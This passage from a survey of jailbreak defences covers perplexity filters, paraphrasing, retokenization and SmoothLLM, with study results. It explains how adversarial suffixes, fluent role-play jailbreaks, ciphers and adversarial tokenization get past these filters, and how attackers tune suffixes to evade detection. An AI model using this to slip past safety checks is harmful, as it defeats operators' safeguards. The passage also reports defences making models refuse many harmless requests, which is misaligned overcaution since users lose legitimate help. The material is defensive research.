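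The filter adds little computation. Jain and colleagues computed the probabilities with the model they were protecting, which has to process the prompt anyway. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's models, notes that a proper implementation might need no extra computation.

### What the filter caught in 2023, and what else it flagged

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on suffix attacks against five open models. The plain filter let through about 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM-6B and none of those on the other four models. The other filter blocked every attack.

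They then ran the filters on the harmless instructions from AlpacaEval. On average the plain filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with large differences between models:

| Model computing the perplexity | Harmless prompts flagged, plain filter | Harmless prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
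| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |

These rates depend on an odd choice of threshold. Jain and colleagues set $T$ to the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, and the windowed threshold to the highest perplexity of any chunk of those requests. This guarantees that no undisguised AdvBench request trips the filter, which makes sense if the filter only has to detect suffixes and the model's training makes it refuse undisguised requests. But AdvBench requests are short instructions in plain English, and real users write in many more ways. The false-positive rate therefore resulted from what AdvBench contains, and nobody had decided how many harmless prompts the filter could acceptably block.

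More usually, the operator decides what share $\alpha$ of harmless prompts it is willing to flag, scores a sample of real traffic, and sets the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. Jain and colleagues measured a single point on the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Since the gibberish suffixes of 2023 scored so high, a higher threshold might have removed many false alarms while letting few attacks through.

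### Attackers who also aim for low perplexity

An attacker who knows about the filter will look for a suffix that is both effective and probable. Jain and colleagues simulated this on 100 AdvBench requests by adding low perplexity to the optimiser's objective, with a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.1, almost all the attacks got past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. At that weight, the attacks succeeded about as often as the requests did without a suffix, and higher weights reduced the success rate further.

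At the same weight, shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, while shortening it to 5 raised it only to 34%. The share of attacks that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% with 20 tokens to 32% with 10 and 27% with 5. Jain and colleagues report success and evasion separately, so we only know that at most 32% of the 10-token attacks did both.

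This result was striking for anyone used to images, where a gradient search can usually fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. Jain and colleagues attributed it largely to the weakness of the optimiser, and the results for different suffix lengths support this explanation. A good search should succeed at least about as often with 20 tokens as with 10. This one did much worse with 20, probably because it had far more combinations to cover on the same budget. The test therefore shows that this particular search could not find strings that were both fluent and effective in text, where search is hard. It doesn't show that such strings are rare, and people had been writing fluent jailbreaks by hand since 2022.

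By 2024, several attack programs with better search methods explicitly aimed for readable suffixes, and attack designers expected to need low perplexity. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, adapted popular attacks to a different kind of perplexity filter, which uses a lookup table of how often short runs of tokens occur in ordinary text. Their filter let through 99.9% of normal text. Success rates were lower than earlier papers had reported, but optimisation-based attacks still worked and did better than attacks written by a language model.

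The two tests are not quite comparable because the later one used a far more lenient filter, which flagged 0.1% of normal text rather than 6% or 9%. A stricter threshold would presumably have stopped more of the adapted attacks. But the lenient threshold is closer to what would be workable for a busy service, so the later result is a better guide to practice.

Windowed filters can still detect fluent suffixes that whole-prompt perplexity misses. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five programs, most of them designed to produce natural-looking text, and picked 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar spread of perplexity. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where guessing gives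 0.5. Whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models because the harmless prompts were chosen to match the attacks on that measure. The best windowed filter for each model still scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on the same prompts.

### Adding length, position and spelling

If perplexity alone produces too many false alarms, a second measurement might help. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used prompt length as that second measurement. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for 1,407 prompts with machine-made suffixes and about 175,000 harmless prompts from various sources.

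Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts did too, and a few scored ten times higher than the attacks. These harmless prompts were often very short. A single word or phrase has little context to make it predictable, and code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English raise the score further. Suffix attacks are fairly long because they add a string to a complete request, so high perplexity is much stronger evidence of an attack in a long prompt than in a short one.

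Meaningless text can also have low perplexity. Some prompts in the attack set ended in only a row of repeated punctuation marks, left over from the start of the search. Their perplexity was below 18 because a repeated symbol is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas excluded these prompts because nobody had shown that they worked as attacks.

They trained a classifier on the two measurements with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. To score it they used $F_2$, which combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) and gives recall more weight:

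$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier scored 94.2% on the test set, compared with 87.2% for the best simple threshold (about 1,000). It missed 4 of 359 working suffix prompts. The published scores imply about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts, which would be far lower than the 6.3% rate reported by Jain and colleagues.

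That figure is probably too optimistic for a real service. The training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and the training and test attacks came from the same program, run by someone who wasn't trying to avoid detection. Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to the full range of real conversations.

*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) labels each token as normal or adversarial instead of judging the prompt as a whole. A token is more likely to be labelled adversarial if it is improbable or if its neighbours are labelled adversarial. The neighbours matter because an adversarial suffix is an unbroken run of tokens, whereas a lone rare word is usually harmless. The output can be a heatmap over the text, which would help a person reviewing a flagged prompt.

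Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep a running total instead. At each token they measure entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its prediction over possible next tokens. They take the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's text, as a baseline. If $Z_t$ is the distance above that baseline at token $t$, the total is

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

and the alarm goes off when it crosses a threshold. One odd token raises the total briefly and ordinary text brings it back to zero, while a suffix keeps pushing it up. Because the total has no fixed window, it avoids the problem of a chunk that is half suffix and half request.

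On Llama-2-7B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed filter, though the windowed filter did better on one of the six models. The running total seems to matter more than the use of entropy, since accumulating ordinary token improbability in the same way gave 0.92 on Llama-2-7B. The method is still not precise enough to block prompts by itself. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the reported figures imply that it also flagged around a fifth of the harmless prompts, though these were deliberately difficult.

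*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes the detector that needs the least computation of the group. It uses the average number of characters per token, rather than probabilities, to catch requests that an attacker has disguised with a cipher or an encoding. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words and word parts but has to build unfamiliar strings from short fragments. In one example, a passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a simple cipher (2.1 characters per token).

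One filter flags a prompt as encoded when its average number of characters per token falls below a threshold. In a test on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, it was more than 99% accurate with thresholds between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, and applying it over a sliding window finds encoded passages inside normal text. Chinese and Arabic also score low on this measure, so the filter needs a second tokenizer to recognise them.

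Zychlinski and Kainan did not test their filter on optimised suffixes, and there is little reason to expect it to be as accurate on them. A suffix search picks tokens from the model's own vocabulary, which contains many long ones. Their filter is better seen as a complement to perplexity, which did not clearly separate their encoded prompts from the originals.

### Rare attacks and the cost of a false alarm

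The service described earlier receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. If its filter wrongly flags 8.9% of harmless requests, the average for the windowed filter in 2023, it produces about 89,000 false alarms a day. Even if the filter catches every attack, only about one flagged request in 90 is an attack. For half of the flagged requests to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Jain and colleagues accepted that refusing roughly one harmless request in ten would be untenable.

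A filter may flag more harmless prompts in real traffic than the operator planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a windowed perplexity filter to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions, then ran it on prompts that people had sent to chatbots. It flagged between 12% and 17% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. The curated sample contained only 200 prompts, but chance would not explain most of these rates. They also found that thresholds carried over better between collections of real user prompts.

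False alarms do less harm if the system doesn't automatically refuse flagged prompts. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. A false alarm then adds some computation and a short delay, but the user still gets an answer. If the 90,000 flagged requests in the example go to a slower and more careful check, that check runs on only 9% of the traffic.

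Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this arrangement with Llama Guard, Meta's trained safety classifier, which took about half a second per prompt. Their test stream had 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them suffix attacks. When they used their running total to choose which prompts to send on, the first version of Llama Guard ran on 42% fewer prompts and the second on 34% fewer, with no loss in the combined score for precision and recall. A windowed perplexity filter in the same role gave reductions of 18% and 14%. These reductions are useful but smaller than the 9% example suggests. The harmless prompts in this stream were unusually improbable, and more than half of all prompts still had to go to the classifier to keep detection at the same level.

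A more serious weakness is that the second check never runs on prompts the filter lets through, so the pair can't catch more attacks than the filter flags. The only attacks in the test stream were suffix attacks, which suited the filter. Against other jailbreaks, a service that runs its safety classifier only on prompts the filter flags could be less protected than one that runs the classifier on everything. Running both on every prompt and heeding a flag from either avoids this, but gives up the savings in computation.

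### Why fluent jailbreaks pass

Perplexity measures how predictable a prompt's wording is, so it doesn't directly reflect what the prompt asks for. Role-play scenarios and persuasive cover stories consist of normal sentences, so their tokens are about as predictable as those of any other prompt. In the invented example, a fluent jailbreak at 3 nats per token would have a perplexity of 20, the same as the ordinary request. A filter could only catch it with a threshold below 20, which would also flag the ordinary request and many others like it. Measuring perplexity over windows of the text doesn't help, because no part is unusually unpredictable.

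The classifier of Alon and Kamfonas missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in its test set, whose perplexity was similar to that of regular text. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested 28 hand-written attack methods and found that filtering by perplexity tended to flag harmless prompts more than jailbreaks. The paper suggests this happened because the jailbreaks had low perplexity while the harmless prompts had fairly high perplexity. Lowering the threshold then adds false alarms faster than it catches attacks. In the report on Gemini, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a prompt injection attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produces readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, a variant of the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials with fluent jailbreaks.

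Tehabsim and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering twelve families of published attacks. After they reset the windowed filter to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, it caught between 12% and 25% of attacks, averaged over the families. Much of this average came from one type of suffix attack, which the filter caught every time on three of the four models. The average for the other eleven families works out at between 11% and 18%, whereas flagging prompts at random at the same rate would have caught about 5%. None of these attackers was trying to avoid the filter.

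## Paraphrasing and retokenizing prompts

A service can change a suspected attack prompt instead of refusing it. Jain and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In paraphrasing, a second model rewords the prompt. This reduced the success rate of suffix attacks to roughly that of the same requests without a suffix. Retokenizing changes only how the text is split into tokens. It helped much less, and it made one model refuse fewer harmful requests that had no suffix.

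Later tests only partly confirm the 2023 pattern. Paraphrasing still weakens suffix attacks, but by less than in 2023, and its results against fluent jailbreaks vary widely. Both paraphrasing and retokenizing can also make a model answer undisguised harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

### How a paraphrase removes a suffix

Paraphrasing is the text counterpart of image defences that encode a picture in a compact form and then reconstruct it. Suppose someone asks how to bake bread without yeast and adds 20 tokens of gibberish. A paraphraser might produce "What is a way to make bread with no yeast?" This keeps the meaning of the question but drops the gibberish, which has no meaning to paraphrase. A suffix that depends on exact tokens is also unlikely to work after even a small change.

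Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens. They then gave the paraphrased attacks to three models:

| Model | Success rate with suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, the last two columns nearly match. Paraphrasing seems to have removed the suffix and left each model with a plain harmful request, which the model refused about as often as usual. On Vicuna, none of the attacks that had failed before paraphrasing succeeded afterwards.

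Alpaca answered 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix, so removing the suffix could hardly help. The rate fell to 88% because GPT-3.5 sometimes recognised a request as harmful and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase, which Alpaca then received as its prompt. Jain and colleagues point out that this could be a second benefit, because an attack now has to get past the paraphraser's refusal training too. The benefit was small in this test. Paraphrasing mostly restores the refusals a model would give without the suffix and adds few new ones.

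### The cost to ordinary users

Paraphrasing the harmless AlpacaEval instructions lowered the quality score by around 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the drop probably occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then treated the answer as the user's message and thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit on paraphrases may also have lowered the scores, since a long instruction can't fit within it without losing detail.

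Some requests also depend on their exact wording. If a user asks for corrections to a paragraph or a line of code, a paraphraser that rewords it ruins the task. Jain and colleagues expected larger losses in performance when a prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate.

They therefore saw paraphrasing as most realistic for prompts that a detector has already flagged. If the detector raises a false alarm, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. But if the detector is a perplexity filter, most fluent jailbreaks would get past it and reach the model unchanged.

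### How far secrecy protects the paraphraser

An attacker who knows the paraphraser can attack it too. Jain and colleagues found an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, return all 10 tokens of an adversarial string. They did this for one string, to show that it was possible. They thought the attack would be harder if the paraphraser and its instructions were secret, and left open whether an attack built on one paraphraser would transfer to another.

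Keeping the paraphrasing model secret probably makes suffix attacks harder, because the attacker needs an unknown model to copy a meaningless string exactly, and that model may word its output differently each time. But relying on secrecy alone would be risky. In 2023, suffixes found on small open models transferred to commercial systems, and in later work on images, attacks built against one cleaning method often worked on others. Companies would also plausibly use only a few models as paraphrasers, so an attacker could try the likely ones first and test the results on the live service.

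Keeping the paraphraser secret doesn't help against attacks that don't depend on exact wording. A fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, which a good paraphraser is supposed to preserve, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model rewrites the prompt, or even that any model does.

### Splitting words into unusual tokens

Because paraphrasing can change a request in unexpected ways, Jain and colleagues also tried a milder defence, retokenizing the prompt. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to divide text into tokens. The tokenizer starts with single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pairs, following a list based on the most common pairs in a large body of text.

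A tokenizer might build up "study" and "ing" through a series of merges, then join them into the single token "studying" with a final merge. BPE-dropout skips merges at random. If it skips the final one, the model gets "study" and "ing" as separate tokens, and if it skips more, the pieces are smaller. A dropout rate of 0 gives the normal tokens, and a rate of 1 leaves only characters or bytes. The text stays the same, but it takes up more tokens and so uses more of the model's limited context window.

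Jain and colleagues guessed that an adversarial suffix depends on a particular combination of tokens, so splitting those tokens might break it. They tried dropout rates up to 0.8 and averaged four runs, since the splits are random. A rate of 0.4 worked best on Vicuna and Guanaco:

| Model | With suffix, normal tokens | With suffix, dropout 0.4 | Request alone, normal tokens | Request alone, dropout 0.4 |
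|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The suffix still had a large effect on Vicuna after retokenization: harmful requests succeeded 52% of the time with the suffix and 11% without it. Paraphrasing had reduced the rate with the suffix to 5%. Retokenization didn't make attacks on Falcon less successful, but Falcon refused few harmful requests to begin with.

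Retokenization also made Vicuna answer plain harmful requests nearly twice as often, though from a low starting point. At higher dropout rates, harmful requests to Guanaco succeeded about as often with the suffix as without it, partly because the model refused fewer of the plain requests. Jain and colleagues read some of the replies to check that they were coherent.

Retokenizing prompts moderately reduced the quality of responses to ordinary users. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.41% to 47.64% for Vicuna and from 53.23% to 48.94% for Guanaco.

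Jain and colleagues also tested suffixes made of single characters, which have no merges to skip. With dropout on, these succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, no more than requests with no suffix, and 50% of the time on Guanaco, about the same as the original attack. But this was a weak adaptive attack, because the search for the suffixes used normal tokens and didn't account for the random splitting. It also didn't average over many random draws, as attackers had done to beat random defences of image classifiers.

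### Why refusals may depend on the usual tokens

Retokenizing a request can make a model refuse less often, even though the words haven't changed. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse harmful requests in their normal tokenization, and that this training doesn't carry over well to other ways of splitting the text. This explanation fits Wei and colleagues' more general point that models understand more forms of a request than they have learned to refuse.

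Separate evidence suggests that models understand oddly split text. The original training data contain many misspellings and broken words, which may teach a model to read unusual token sequences. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that training on instructions also matters. It enabled a small Llama model to respond fluently to oddly tokenized instructions, mainly because the training format marked the user's message and the reply as separate turns. The understanding isn't perfect. Models from the Llama-3.1-8B family could repeat a word given in unusual tokens, but they tended to treat it as misspelled when it wasn't.

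*Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) supports the other half of the explanation, that a model's refusals are less robust than its understanding. On two of three open models, changing only the tokenization of a harmful request was competitive with established jailbreak methods. A defence that retokenizes every prompt at random could therefore make some harmful requests slightly more likely to succeed, although random splits should be much less effective at this than deliberately chosen ones.

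If the explanation is right, training models on randomly split text should help. Jain and colleagues proposed fine-tuning with BPE-dropout so that models would learn to refuse retokenized requests too. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support, though its experiments measured accuracy on language tasks, not refusals. Fine-tuning a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters with BPE-dropout made it more accurate on oddly tokenized inputs, including adversarially tokenized ones. Methods that sample more evenly from the possible splits did as well or better.

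### Paraphrasing against more attacks and newer models

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested paraphrasing on Vicuna again, with many more attacks. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) ran 13 attacks on 50 harmful requests, and paraphrasing lowered the average success rate from 61.2% to 37.9%. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 attacks, all of which became less successful. Their average success rate works out at about 27%, down from 51%. *TeleAI-Safety* still classed paraphrasing as a defence of limited effectiveness, since other defences did considerably better.

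Both benchmarks included the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues. Paraphrasing reduced its success from 82% to 34% in the first and from 58% to 32% in the second, compared with a fall from 79% to 5% in 2023. The requests and judges were different, so it's hard to know how much of the remaining third came from suffixes that still worked and how much from requests Vicuna would have answered anyway. Perplexity filtering, which blocks prompts instead of rewriting them, worked much better against these gibberish suffixes, leaving the attack with a success rate of 2% in one benchmark and 3% in the other.

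The results for fluent jailbreaks conflict. One attack has a language model keep rewording a request until the target model answers. After paraphrasing, its success rate went from 64% to 66% in Zhang and colleagues' test, a difference of one request out of 50, but fell from 74% to 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. For an attack based on layers of fiction, the rate rose from 70% to 78% in the first test and fell from 68% to 40% in the second. Zhang and colleagues warn that many apparent successes of the fiction attack were harmless stories or repetitions of the question.

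A few attacks still worked well after paraphrasing, even in the more favourable of the two benchmarks. An attack that adapts over several turns of conversation succeeded 66% of the time, down from 77%. The success rate of another, which asks about the past, fell from 54% to 43%. One would expect this of attacks that depend on what the user says rather than on the exact wording.

Some newer models resist suffix attacks even without a defence, so for them paraphrasing has largely lost the main benefit seen in 2023. Without any defence, Chen and colleagues' suffix attack succeeded 58% of the time on Vicuna but only 4% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3% on a Qwen-2.5 model. Exceptions include DeepSeek-R1, on which the attack succeeded 45% of the time.

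The most favourable assessment comes from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who tested nine defences across 49 models, including commercial ones, in *PandaGuard*. They found paraphrasing among the most effective at lowering attack success, and called it a "practical middle ground" between safety, computing requirements and quality of answers. Their standard was strict, counting an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum score of 10. By that standard, attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 succeeded less than 3% of the time even without a defence, which left little room for improvement. An average over so many models and attacks can also hide the combinations in which paraphrasing fails.

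One such failure may appear in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), which tested attacks on seven open models but paraphrasing on only two. Each of the two models received 20 prompts, half using role play and half disguised by means such as ciphers, and did its own paraphrasing. With paraphrasing, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B.

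The rise on Mistral, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance. The fall on Llama is larger, but the judge for this part of the study was faulty. It searched for stock refusal phrases and missed those written with curly apostrophes, so it counted some refusals as successful attacks, most often for Llama-3.1-8B. Niloy and Rahaman call the results provisional. They tested neither suffix attacks nor retokenization, so their results don't show whether the 2023 findings hold for newer models. They do give a reason to test paraphrasing on each model before relying on it.

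Using several rewrites instead of one may not help against fluent jailbreaks. When Pratap and colleagues had six newer models vote over meaning-preserving rewrites, the jailbreaks succeeded 16.0% of the time on average, compared with 13.3% without the defence.

### What both defences do to undisguised requests

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* provides the broadest later test of retokenization, and it covers paraphrasing too. It used six open models released in 2024 and gave them unsafe questions with no jailbreak at all, so the results show what the defences do to a model's ordinary refusals. Each model paraphrased its own prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe questions that each model failed to refuse:

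| Model | No defence | Retokenization | Self-paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 13.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 16.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 25.5% | 31.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.5% | 18.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 18.5% | 19.1% |

Retokenization made four of the six models less safe, which extends the 2023 finding on Vicuna to newer models. Paraphrasing made five of them less safe, which the 2023 results gave little reason to expect. The paper attributes this to paraphrases often preserving the harmful intent, but that only explains why paraphrasing fails to help, not why it makes models less safe. It may do so by turning a blunt request into a more neutral one that the model is less likely to recognise as harmful.

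The defences also reduced usefulness more than they had in 2023. On a test of following precise instructions, retokenization cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 75% to 39%, and self-paraphrase cut it to 18%. The paraphrases may have dropped details such as a required length or format, which would explain the 18%. On school mathematics problems, either defence cut the model's accuracy from 81% to about 64%.

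Retokenization also made the models refuse more harmless requests, often while refusing fewer harmful ones. The models fully refused between 1.6% and 2.8% of ordinary user requests without a defence, and between 11% and 40% with retokenization. Some of these refusals may have been confusion. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, Vicuna responded to a heavily split prompt by saying it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

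The evidence on whether paraphrasing causes extra refusals is less consistent. With paraphrasing, Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of only 0.67% across nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, but the model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, up from 8%. Zhang and colleagues found that Vicuna's refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 5.2% to 3.6%. The choice of paraphraser could explain some of this difference, since a cautious one may refuse to rewrite a harmless question that sounds dangerous. The choice of paraphraser also affects how long a user waits. When Mistral-7B paraphrased each prompt before answering it, Niloy and Rahaman measured an average of 7.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 4.2 seconds without the defence.

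## Defences that vote over altered copies or erase parts of the prompt

Certified defences come with a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind and size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check applied this idea to jailbreaks in 2023. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote over the answers, while erase-and-check runs a safety filter on shortened versions of the prompt. Both work well against adversarial suffixes. Their proofs don't cover fluent jailbreaks, and an audit in August 2026 found little evidence that either defence stops them.

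### Randomised smoothing for images

Both defences borrow from a method for images called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

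The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of the original image and those of the attacked image overlap heavily. A label that wins by a wide margin on the original must therefore also win on the attacked version. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far this argument reaches. Suppose $f$ gives the top label to noisy copies with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change whose Euclidean length is below

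$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, $R$ is about 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

The theorem holds regardless of how $f$ works, so it applies to networks too large to analyse directly. The defender cannot compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for such a network and instead estimates them from many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

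The guarantees are proven, but they cover only small changes to an image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5, using a classifier that labelled 67% of unattacked images correctly. A change of length 0.5 could move 1,000 colour values by about 4 steps out of 255 each, or all 150,000 values in a typical image by about a third of a step each.

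*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this noise has no direct equivalent in text because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Text versions of smoothing instead replace characters, hide tokens or reword sentences, and each method needs its own proof.

### How SmoothLLM votes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that adversarial suffixes are fragile. An optimiser tunes the exact string, and changing 10% of its characters at random could bring the attack success rate below 1%. Their defence has three steps:

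1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a random share $q$ of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know where a suffix is or whether there is one.
2. Have the model answer every copy, and have a judge mark each answer as jailbroken or not.
3. If more than half the answers are jailbroken, return one of those. Otherwise return one of the others.

The vote decides whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. The judge used for suffix attacks only looked for stock refusal phrases, so it also marked ordinary answers to harmless questions as jailbroken. This is why the defence sometimes deliberately returns an answer marked as jailbroken.

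Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one random alteration defeats the attack. The copies are independent, so the vote works like $N$ tosses of a biased coin, and the probability that the defence succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{j \ge N/2} \frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

where $j$ is the number of safe answers. With ten copies, five safe answers are enough, since a tie goes to the defender. The vote then exaggerates whatever advantage one side already has:

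| Chance that one alteration defeats the attack ($\alpha$) | Chance that the ten-copy vote does |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.006% |

When $\alpha$ is below about 0.4, the vote protects less well than simply answering one altered copy.

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that a random alteration hits at least $k$ suffix characters. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, the suffix has $m_S$ of them, and the defence replaces $M$ characters at scattered positions. Ignoring the small chance that a replacement matches the original character,

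$$\alpha \approx \frac{1}{C(m,M)} \sum_{i \ge k} C(m_S,\,i)\; C(m-m_S,\,M-i)$$

where $C(a,b)$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. The formula follows Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, since the original paper's formula seems to contain a slip in its first term.

The result is very sensitive to $k$. An average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, around nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes are enough to break the attack, $\alpha$ is about 0.79 and ten copies give roughly 99% protection. If it takes twelve changes, $\alpha$ drops to just under 0.1 and the protection to about 0.1%.

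### What SmoothLLM achieved and what it cost

Without a defence, the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1% with scattered replacements and more than six copies. With only two copies, the rate on Vicuna fell to 13.9%. For their main comparison across attacks, Robey and colleagues tried 30 combinations of $N$ and $q$ and plotted the best, which somewhat overstates how well the defence works.

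A separate comparison tested SmoothLLM at one fixed setting, with ten copies and 5% of characters changed. SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter each cut the suffix attack's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against an attack in which a language model keeps rewording the request, cutting its success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. The perplexity filter reduced these rates only to 81% and 43%.

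The defence needs $N$ times as many model runs as answering the prompt once, but the user may not have to wait $N$ times as long. On Vicuna, Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, presumably because the copies ran in parallel. A service that already uses all its hardware would need around ten times as much to run ten copies. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker still does most of the computation, since finding one suffix took about 256,000 model runs. But the attacker does this only once per suffix, while the service runs the extra copies for every prompt, including harmless ones.

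Changing characters in the prompt also makes the answers worse. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed in one continuous block. With scattered replacements, which gave the best protection, it fell to 64.3%.

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote comes out safe. This variant kept full performance on an instruction-following test. They report that it still blocks attacks, but it is hard to see how the rule as described could block them, because a suffix that fails in the altered copies still works in the original.

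### Testing the assumption behind the guarantee

An early abstract of *SmoothLLM* claimed "provable guarantees on attack mitigation". The abstract of the 2024 revision doesn't mention guarantees, and the revised text describes $k$-instability as a simplifying assumption. SmoothLLM's theorem holds only for attacks that fail in the assumed way, so its guarantee is weaker than that of Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem holds for any change up to a given size.

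Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real suffixes do break that way, using two 7-billion-parameter models. The success rate fell smoothly as they changed more characters and didn't drop to zero at any particular number. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive however many characters changed. They propose a weaker condition, that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the formula for $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. On their curve, six changed characters are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and they estimate that ten copies would then typically give at least 95% protection.

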